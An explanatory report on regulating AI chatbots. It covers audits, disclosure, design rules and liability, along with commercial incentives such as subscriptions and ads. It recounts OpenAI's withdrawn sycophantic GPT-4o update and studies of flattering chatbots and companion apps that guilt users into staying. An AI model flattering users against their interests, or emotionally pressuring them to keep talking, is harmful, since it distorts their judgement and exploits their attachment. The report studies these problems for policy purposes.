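# Independent Regulation of AI Products: Checking Developers' Safeguards and Commercial Incentives

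## What does an outside check on an AI company consist of?

Independent regulation of AI products is oversight of chatbots and similar systems by bodies outside the companies that make them, such as government agencies, courts and auditors. An AI company usually designs its own product's safeguards and decides how to test them, but it also earns money from use that those safeguards may reduce. Outside oversight is meant to check whether the safeguards work and, where the law allows, to make the company change them.

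Much of the debate concerns general-purpose chatbots, programs that answer in ordinary language on anything from homework to a failing marriage. About half of American adults used chatbots in 2026, and about one adult in four used them almost daily, according to survey figures in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature.

A *developer* is a company that trains an AI model, the statistical system that a chatbot runs on. An *operator* is a company that makes a product built on a model available to users. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while a small firm that pays to use another company's model and sells it as a virtual friend is only an operator. State laws on severe risks from powerful models generally bind developers, and laws on chatbots for children generally bind operators. A *safeguard* is any measure meant to keep a product from causing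 harm, such as a crisis referral, a content filter or a time limit. *Engagement* is how much people use a product. Companies measure it by daily users, session length, messages sent or the share of users who return. Some safeguards, such as time limits, are designed to reduce engagement.

### One chatbot update, from training to withdrawal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually full record of how a company makes these decisions. OpenAI published it after withdrawing an update to ChatGPT within days of its release. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

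OpenAI started with a model that had already learned to produce text and tuned it on examples of good answers. It then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI chose the signals and how much each one counted. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company later came to believe that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

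OpenAI then ran several checks. Automated tests measured personality and skills such as mathematics and coding. Staff experts talked to the model to judge how it felt to use. Safety tests, which could block a launch, focused mostly on harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. Finally, a small number of users received the new version in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product by users' ratings and usage patterns. No launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of its release process.

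Some of the experts thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the trial users seemed to like the update, so OpenAI launched it. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday, early use and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

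OpenAI made every one of these decisions. It picked the training signals and the tests, decided which tests could stop a launch, weighed the experts' doubts against the users' approval, and chose when to pull the update. Outsiders supplied ratings and, for the company's most advanced models, some of the red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but none of them had a veto. OpenAI later admitted that the launch was "the wrong call" and promised that behaviour problems would block future releases, though it can also revise that promise.

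### Who does the checking

Under self-regulation, companies write, apply and check their own rules. The advantage is that a company's staff know the product best and can change it the same day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the most advanced developers, gives two reasons why self-regulation is insufficient. The people who built a system may not foresee how it will fail in the world. They also work for a company that wants to release its product, and safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early.

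The company can instead hire a contractor, who may notice problems that its staff miss. But if the company sets the questions and the deadline and controls what the contractor may publish, outsiders have little more reason to trust the result than an internal report. In practice, it can be hard to distinguish this kind of contract work from an independent check. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

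An *independent audit* is an examination by an outside party of whether a company's claims are true and its practices meet a stated standard. The auditor controls the examination and its conclusion. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an auditing bill, includes terms that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has proposed for such an evaluator. The evaluator would have no financial interest in the developer. It would have access to the developer's unredacted risk report and most capable models, and would publish a review saying where it disagreed. It would have to keep trade secrets and national security information confidential, but the developer could generally not restrict what else it published.

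Only a public authority can legally compel an AI company to act, and it does not always use that power. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 encouraged companies to share models with government auditors a month before release but left the decision to them (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Ten days later, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

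### Five tools

An outside checker needs tools to act with, and the same agency can use more than one. It might read a company's disclosures one year and sue it the next. The main tools differ in timing, information and force.

| Tool | Who acts | When | With what information | Power to compel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | The company reports; officials and the public read | Before release, at set intervals, after incidents | The company's own account | Penalties for failing to report; otherwise public pressure |
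| Audit | An outside examiner | At set intervals or after major changes | Internal records, systems and staff, as far as access extends | None directly; others must act on the findings |
| Design rule | Lawmakers set it, the company builds to it, officials or users enforce it | From the date the rule takes effect | What lawmakers knew when they wrote it, then evidence of breaches | The product must have, or lack, the named feature |
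| Approval before release | A public authority | Before the product reaches users | Test results and files that the authority can demand | The authority can refuse or withdraw permission |
| Liability after harm | Injured people or officials sue; a court decides | After an injury or violation | Evidence from both sides, including internal documents | Damages, and sometimes an order to change the product |

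Disclosure is the lightest of these checks. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced models, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they handle certain high-risk situations. It also creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state, protects whistleblowers and sets a civil penalty that the state's attorney general can enforce, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). The developer still writes the documents, and readers can't easily tell whether a well-written risk assessment is also thorough.

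The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would combine verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, with evaluation, which measures how a system or an organisation performs. An auditor cannot order the company to do anything, so the findings have force only if somebody acts on them, such as a regulator who can impose a fine or a large customer who can take its business elsewhere.

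A design rule specifies what a company must build. California's SB 243 of 2025 covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), when an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind that user to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone with a test account can check whether the reminder appears. Lawmakers first have to decide which features are harmful, which is harder. JCOTS found little scientific evidence so far of general causal links between particular features and emotional harm, and warned that both untested policies and waiting carry risks.

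Approval before release puts the burden of proof on the developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for it in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), with the US Federal Aviation Administration as his example. Under his proposal, advanced models would have to pass technical testing and auditing, and the government would block or reverse the release of those that failed. Delay costs a company sales, so the authority has great leverage and its errors are expensive. Chatbots change much more often than aircraft designs. OpenAI released five major updates to a single ChatGPT model in about a year, each involving new training, so an approval system would need a rule for which updates count as a new product.

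Liability applies after something has gone wrong. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after the suicide of her son Sewell, who according to the lawsuit had fallen in love with one of its characters (CTV News, *California enacts first US law requiring AI chatbot safety measures*). The prospect of damages can make a company careful in advance, but unevenly, because many injuries never lead to a suit. Some statutes make suing easier by granting a private right of action, which allows injured people, and not only officials, to sue. SB 243 grants this right and lets a successful claimant recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

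### Safeguards that fail and incentives that conflict

People arguing about AI oversight often conflate two problems. The first is that a safeguard may not work. For example, a crisis referral may not appear, or an age check may let a ten-year-old through. The second is that a product's commercial success may depend on behaviour that may harm its users, even when every safeguard works as the company described.

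The April 2025 update involved some of each. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the published statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. An auditor could have found that gap by comparing the Model Spec with the list of tests. The weight OpenAI gave to users' approval was a harder problem. People can enjoy flattery that does them no good, and a company that depends on pleasing its users has a reason to treat their enjoyment as proof of quality. The conflict here was mild. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone there intended to make the model flatter users, and the company withdrew the update quickly.

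A much older case separates commercial incentives from technical faults more clearly. In the 1980s American Airlines offered its computerised booking system to other airlines. An audit found that the program listed American's own flights first even when they were longer or more expensive, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 813. Questioned during a congressional investigation, the airline's president did not deny it and called the preferential display "the competitive raison d'etre" of the system. The software was working as the company intended, so although the audit revealed the practice, regulation was needed to address it.

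The same could happen with a chatbot. Suppose an operator sells a virtual companion that always refers users in crisis to help, but also pleads with users who try to say goodbye, because people who stay longer are more likely to keep paying. If the law requires the referral and has no rule about the pleading, an auditor with complete access will report full compliance. The auditor might mention the pleading in the report, but the operator could continue it. Brundage and colleagues, who include addiction to AI among the risks that auditors should examine, accept that auditing does not replace regulation and that there must be meaningful standards to audit against.

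The June 2026 version of SB 1119, a California bill on children's use of companion chatbots, required measures to stop a chatbot from giving "excessively sycophantic" responses or discouraging a child from taking breaks. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that version defined sycophantic as validating a user's preferences or desires with the primary purpose or effect of optimising engagement. Outsiders can seldom establish purpose from a transcript. Someone would have to examine the reward signals and usage data, so a rule against harmful incentives may be hard to enforce unless an auditor has access to them.

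### From voluntary commitments to state laws, 2023–2026

Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) describes eight voluntary commitments that the companies agreed with the White House in July 2023, including internal and external red-teaming. According to the text in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, and the companies intended all eight to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

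States enacted the first binding rules. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 and SB 243 in October. A July 2025 draft of SB 243 required regular independent audits of chatbot platforms, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law dropped that requirement. JCOTS counted sixteen states that had passed chatbot legislation by the end of July 2026.

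Illinois became the first state to require audits of large developers of advanced AI models, under a law enacted on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit requirement takes effect in 2028. On September 9, California's governor signed two laws about auditors, one setting criteria for independent verifiers and the other creating a state registry (Xinhua, 2026, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*). SB 1119 followed the next day. It requires operators of companion chatbots to assess the risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits. No other US law contained both requirements, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*.

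Federal legislation lagged behind. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. On November 19, a bipartisan House group released only an outline of its own AI safety legislation (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

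## How can a chatbot's business model work against its users?

Chatbot companies earn money from subscriptions, advertisements and purchases inside the product, and they raise money from investors who expect the product to grow. All four sources reward a company for pleasing people, which often means helping them. They differ mainly in whether another hour of conversation earns the company money or costs it money.

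### Four sources of money

A flat subscription brings in the same amount however much a subscriber uses the chatbot, but every reply uses computing power, so heavy use can turn a profitable customer into an unprofitable one. Suppose a plan costs $20 a month and each reply costs the company one cent. The company keeps $17 from a subscriber who asks for 300 replies, but loses $10 on one who asks for 3,000, so it would benefit if that person used the chatbot less. Real costs are harder to determine. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in August 2025 that the company was "profitable on inference" (the running of finished models), as quoted on Simon Willison's weblog. Altman was speaking of OpenAI's business as a whole, so the company may still lose money on its heaviest subscribers.

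A company that sells subscriptions earns money when users renew. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) presents this as aligning the company's interests with its users', since people whom ChatGPT helps will choose to keep paying. That argument is good for someone who pays for help with spreadsheets and can tell whether they have improved. It is weaker for a lonely subscriber who pays to keep a companion, because attachment can lead people to renew whether or not the relationship does them any good.

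Advertising can make longer conversations profitable. When OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, it charged $60 per thousand views, or six cents each, according to the trade publication PPC Land. In the invented example, a free user's replies cost a cent apiece and bring in nothing. If the company puts a six-cent ad under every fifth reply, it earns an average of 1.2 cents per reply, more than each one costs. Ads also reward a company for knowing what its users might be talked into buying. But they pay for a service that people without $20 a month to spare can use, and some are useful to the people who see them.

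An in-app purchase is an extra that the user buys inside the product, such as more messages or a new voice for a companion. Casual users pay nothing, and buyers get something they chose, but a company can earn a great deal by charging for whatever its users find hardest to give up. Replika, an app for creating AI friends, ran on OpenAI's technology in 2020. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that signs of dependence emerged when Replika began charging for erotic messages. Distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal tendencies. Some OpenAI staff thought it risky to let Replika use the technology, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together.

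A company can also benefit financially from use that nobody pays for. In late 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion, and it had signed deals for up to $1.4 trillion of data centres and chips, according to a Wall Street Journal article reproduced in Low's (2025) *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. A company with such bills needs investors to believe in its growth. OpenAI missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to another Journal report summarised in Techmeme's *OpenAI missed an internal goal of reaching 1B weekly active ChatGPT users*. In June 2026 it filed confidentially to go public, as Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. Free users also supply data, since those who rate replies help improve the next model without being paid. For these reasons a company may welcome heavy users even on a plan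 that loses money on them. Users also benefit when growth comes from a better product.

### How approval becomes behaviour

A company can want growth without anyone there deciding to make its chatbot flatter people. The flattery can arrive through the ordinary way of improving a chatbot, which has four steps:

1. Users rate replies, either with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or by choosing between two replies side by side.
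2. The developer trains a *reward model*, a separate program that takes a reply and predicts how users would rate it. Training requires far more ratings than people could give by hand.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot toward replies that the reward model scores highly.
4. The company compares several trained versions in A/B tests and keeps one that users like and return to.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a user plans to leave a steady job to sell handmade tables and asks a chatbot for its opinion. A flattering reply calls the plan inspired and urges the user to go ahead. A candid reply says that the price of a table doesn't cover the hours of work that go into it, and suggests building tables at weekends first. A hundred users see the flattering reply, and 72 give it a thumbs-up. Another hundred see the candid reply, and 60 give it a thumbs-up. Six months later,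 when nobody is collecting ratings any more, 70 of the hundred who read the candid reply are glad of the advice, compared with 30 of the hundred who read the flattering one.

A good reward model will correctly predict approval of 0.72 for the flattering reply and 0.60 for the candid one. The mistake is judging advice by approval in the first minute.

Training then widens the gap. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, and under the standard form of that penalty, the best the chatbot can do is to shift its odds as follows:

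new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward ÷ β)

β sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets training change the chatbot more. Suppose the chatbot gave the two replies equally often before training and β is 0.05. A twelve-point lead in approval then makes the odds in favor of the flattering reply exp(0.12 ÷ 0.05), or about 11 to 1, so the trained chatbot flatters about 92% of the time.

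Companies normally combine user approval with other signals, and the result depends on how each is weighted. Suppose users rate a candid reply 0.60 and a flattering one 0.72, while expert graders rate them 0.70 and 0.50. If approval and the expert ratings count equally, the candid reply scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.61, and the trained chatbot flatters about 31% of the time. If approval counts for three quarters of the total, the candid reply scores 0.625 and the flattering one 0.665, and the chatbot flatters about 69% of the time. The flattering reply scores higher once approval makes up more than 62.5% of the total. A team could pass that threshold through a change that looked harmless, even if users and experts judged the replies exactly as before.

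User approval can also influence the product test. If 41% of trial users return the next day to a flattering version and 39% to a candid one, the flattering version looks better, even if the developer trained neither on ratings. People who dislike flattery may leave and stop rating replies, which would skew the next round of data further toward flattery.

User feedback is still useful. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A company that ignored its users could easily end up with a chatbot that lectures them. One remedy is to ask people later whether the advice helped, and OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. These measures take longer, however, and a company that releases an update every few months may not want to wait.

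Researchers knew in theory about the danger of sycophancy well before ChatGPT. One warned of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy by 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, resembles the invented example. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and staff called training on their choices "local user preference optimization", according to the article that Low reproduced. One person who worked on it said that once you build a model that copies users' preferences, "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score". Early versions of GPT-4o that were heavily trained this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers.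 Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but the model's success led engineers to keep relying on them in later updates.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was one of these. It combined the new signal from users' ratings with fresher data and changes to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

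Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that engineers built many candidate versions of the chatbot and narrowed them to the handful that did best on intelligence and safety tests. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of the version that won the user trials, known to staff as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. This ties the decision more closely to a commercial measure than OpenAI's own account does, which listed "usage patterns" among the things such trials measure but did not mention whether users came back daily.

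The staff doubts came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found that HH prolonged conversations too much and praised users too extravagantly. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never entered the formal review. If OpenAI's version is right, the main remedy is a better test. But if staff had already recognised the problem without one, as the employees' version suggests, the company also needed someone with the authority to act on their judgement.

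Soon after OpenAI released HH, an update to ChatGPT, users noticed that it flattered them. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. Another asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to that than they realised, according to Wall Street Journal reporting in To Vima. OpenAI acknowledged that the update could also fuel anger, reinforce negative emotions and urge people to act on impulse. When its teams examined the training, they concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

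OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman had just written that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the most extreme version but left a milder form of sycophancy in ChatGPT's default model.

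OpenAI did change how it works. It promised these things:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process.
- Staff judgement alone could be enough to block a launch over the model's behaviour, even when user trials looked good.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers who had agreed to give direct feedback.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

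OpenAI also says it has adjusted its training so that user feedback does not have too much influence. It described GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, as "less effusively agreeable". Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two models that October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

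Many users hated the change. They found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI quickly gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers. This clearly shows the weakness in the subscription argument, because people were paying for a model that Altman said "some users really love" and that also harmed some users. The company retired GPT-4o on February 13, 2026. It publicly cited declining use, but officials also said in internal meetings that they had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, people with knowledge of the decision told the Journal. Only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still talked to it each day, all of them on plans costing at least $20 a month. That could still be hundreds of thousands of people, so OpenAI was willing to upset a sizeable group of paying customers.

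### What companies say they optimise for

In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI wrote that its goal was not to hold people's attention, and that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came for. It said that less time in the product was often a sign of success. On the same day, it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI also said that it watched whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT was useful.

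A company that counts daily users has less reason to prolong sessions than one that counts minutes, because a person who opens ChatGPT for one minute counts as much as someone who talks to it all night. But it still has plenty of reason to encourage a habit. The daily count doesn't distinguish someone who comes back each morning for help with invoices from someone who does so because they no longer confide in anyone else. OpenAI would need other evidence, such as later interviews with users, to tell them apart.

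In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The company was now treating users' return as a target. Its August statement had also said openly that return mattered, but had described it as a sign of usefulness.

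Two months later Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, explain that these signals included the one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The approach had also produced what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump in daily users. Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst of the side effects. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing, so it can make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable. Outsiders can't judge that claim without seeing how much weight OpenAI gives each of these.

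Elon Musk pressed staff at his company xAI to make its chatbot Grok more popular, according to Washington Post reporting in The Nightly's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. In meeting after meeting, he championed "user active seconds", a fine-grained measure of how long people spent with the product. A chatbot can raise that number by drawing out a goodbye, which would not raise a count of daily users.

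Families of ChatGPT users who died by suicide or became delusional allege that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety with GPT-4o. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that eight US states sued in October 2026, arguing that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in order to win users' trust and then abused that trust. OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. The states still have to prove their case. For now, the more detailed evidence about OpenAI's targets comes from employees and internal memos, which show that the company wanted more people to return and knew that user feedback helped bring them back, but not that anyone there set out to make users dependent.

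### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced its advertising plans in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026). It promised that ads would not influence answers, that it would label ads and keep them separate, and that it would not sell users' data or show their conversations to advertisers. It also promised not to optimise for time spent and to put users' trust ahead of revenue. According to a column in Advisor Perspectives (2026), OpenAI would probably keep its promises about separate ads and private data in the short term, but the one about time spent would be harder to maintain.

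The ads began on February 9, for adults in the United States on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. More expensive plans carry none. Growth was fast:

| Date in 2026 | Yearly pace of ad revenue | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | $100 million | United States |
| Late August | $1 billion | More than 40 countries; about 20,000 advertisers |
| October | No figure given | 89 countries; more than 100,000 advertisers over eight months |
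| Early December | $3 billion, after $2 billion before the holidays | No figure given |

The March revenue figure comes from PPC Land and the August one from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives the number of advertisers in August, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* gives the October totals. The December figures are from EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), which warns that a pace measured just after Cyber Monday, a major shopping day, may not last. OpenAI projected about $35 billion in revenue for 2026, so even at the holiday pace, advertising would bring in less than a tenth of that. Subscriptions and business customers still matter far more to the company, but ads let it earn money from free users, who had been a cost.

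OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company chooses ads by the topic of the conversation and can also use a person's past chats and past responses to ads. Users can turn personalisation off. In February the company said it would show the most relevant ad first if several advertisers matched a conversation. By October, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), a language model was interpreting what a person wanted over several turns of conversation and running an auction among advertisers. An auction can take relevance into account as well as price.

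Some of OpenAI's launch rules for ads reduced the conflict with users. The company said it would not show ads to people who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. It also kept ads away from sensitive subjects such as mental health. A long conversation about despair would therefore earn no advertising money directly, but it might strengthen a habit that brings the user back the next day to ask about holidays, when ads could appear. Free users can also refuse ads in exchange for fewer daily messages.

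In an essay that DT Next published in February 2026, a former OpenAI employee who resigned over the company's direction warned that advertising based on people's conversations with chatbots could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet has the tools to understand. People tell chatbots about their medical fears, their relationships and their beliefs about God. OpenAI's promise to keep conversations from advertisers only partly addresses this risk, because OpenAI itself holds the conversations and matches ads to users. The essay also rejects the idea that the only alternative to such advertising is to reserve AI for people who can afford it.

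OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it gave no figures. Outsiders can check some of its promises. Anyone can see whether an ad carries a label, and a researcher could put the same thousand shopping questions to accounts with and without ads and compare the answers. The promise not to optimise for time spent is much harder to check, since longer conversations could result from a more useful product, a change in the reward signals or the choice of which version to release. Only someone with access to OpenAI's training records and trial results could tell which.

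## How strong is the evidence that engaging chatbots harm people?

A company may profit from a chatbot that flatters people and keeps them talking, whether or not those people end up worse off. To test for harm, several teams in 2025 and 2026 compared users of such chatbots with similar people who used a different chatbot or none. They found clear effects on people's judgement after a single conversation, but their results on loneliness and well-being are weaker and partly conflict.

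### Flattery and judgement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a Stanford-led team (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 widely used models endorsed users' conduct more often than people did, by 49 percentage points. On everyday requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned 39% of the time, compared with about 87% for the models. The gap ranged from 38 points for the least flattering model to 55 for the most, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

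Endorsing someone's plan is often good advice, so the researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's members had voted that each of these writers was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts they were shown, which included pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. These rates count only replies that clearly took a side. The typical model did so on 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, so users who ask for advice will hear "you're right" far less often than nine times out of ten.

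The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Those who read the endorsement rated themselves 1.5 to 2 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were 1 to 1.5 points less willing to apologise or make amends. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical chatbot for eight turns. The flattering chatbot made people about one point surer that they were in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had used the critical chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had used the flattering one.

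People rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more and were 13% more inclined to come back. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that a person had written it. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less but were swayed just as much. A law that only requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines would therefore do little about this problem.

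In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after one exchange and did not check whether any friendship suffered. In the live chats they had no independent verdict on who was right, so some of the added confidence may have been justified. Their comparison chatbot also criticized the user, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than flattery making them overconfident.

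In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) also used a neutral chatbot that set out several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with the flattering chatbot did not lead them to blame the other person more, or to consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with the neutral one. Blame is a different measure from willingness to apologise, so both teams could be right. Still, the result suggests that the harm looks larger when the flattering chatbot is compared with one that argues back.

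The same researchers followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a fourth group used none. People with the flattering version ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). This difference of 0.20 standard deviations (SD) would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 42nd percentile. People with the flattering version also became slightly more inclined to take their problems to the chatbot rather than to friends and family, but they did not spend less time with other people.

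When another 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, while those who preferred the challenging version tended to praise its objectivity. A rule against flattery would take away something many adults want, which is a drawback even if the rule is justified.

### Goodbyes in companion apps

A chatbot can also prolong a conversation after the user has decided to end it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps respond to a farewell. A language model played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each used emotional pressure, such as "You're leaving already?"

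The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none, so a companion can evidently work without such replies. The audit does not establish whether anyone at the other companies wanted them. It also covers only users who say goodbye. In three other collections of conversations, people said goodbye in 12% to 23% of them, and more often in long ones.

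To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot named Jessie and then say goodbye. After a friendly farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. When Jessie said it had one more thing to tell them before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Pleading and guilt worked less well but still more than doubled the time people stayed. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. In a sample of those who replied, three quarters repeated that they were leaving.

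The experiment is good evidence that a design can keep people talking against their stated wishes, which some would object to even if it didn't affect their health. But an extra minute and a half of conversation is not an injury, and the participants were paid to talk to a chatbot they didn't know. The experiment doesn't show whether the same line would still work after many nights of use, or whether it would make anyone lose sleep. The pushier lines also made people more likely to say they would quit the app, so a company that uses them may lose customers.

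### Loneliness and dependence

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used automated classifiers to look for signs of emotion, such as loneliness or affection, in more than 3 million conversations. Most people used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional exchanges, so an average over all users would hide most of what happens in this group. The researchers also surveyed 4,076 users. The heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice feature were slightly more likely than others to consider it a friend, and a little more upset when its voice or personality changed.

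The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a four-week trial that asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. It randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. The March 2025 version reported that voice users ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, but that this advantage faded with heavy use. A revised version reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions.

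In both versions, people who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse. In the first version, they were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot at the end, and socialised less. But the researchers had assigned the voice and the topic, not the amount of time. They took account of how lonely each person was at the start, which helps but doesn't rule out other explanations. Someone whose marriage breaks down in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could not show whether ChatGPT itself made people more or less lonely.

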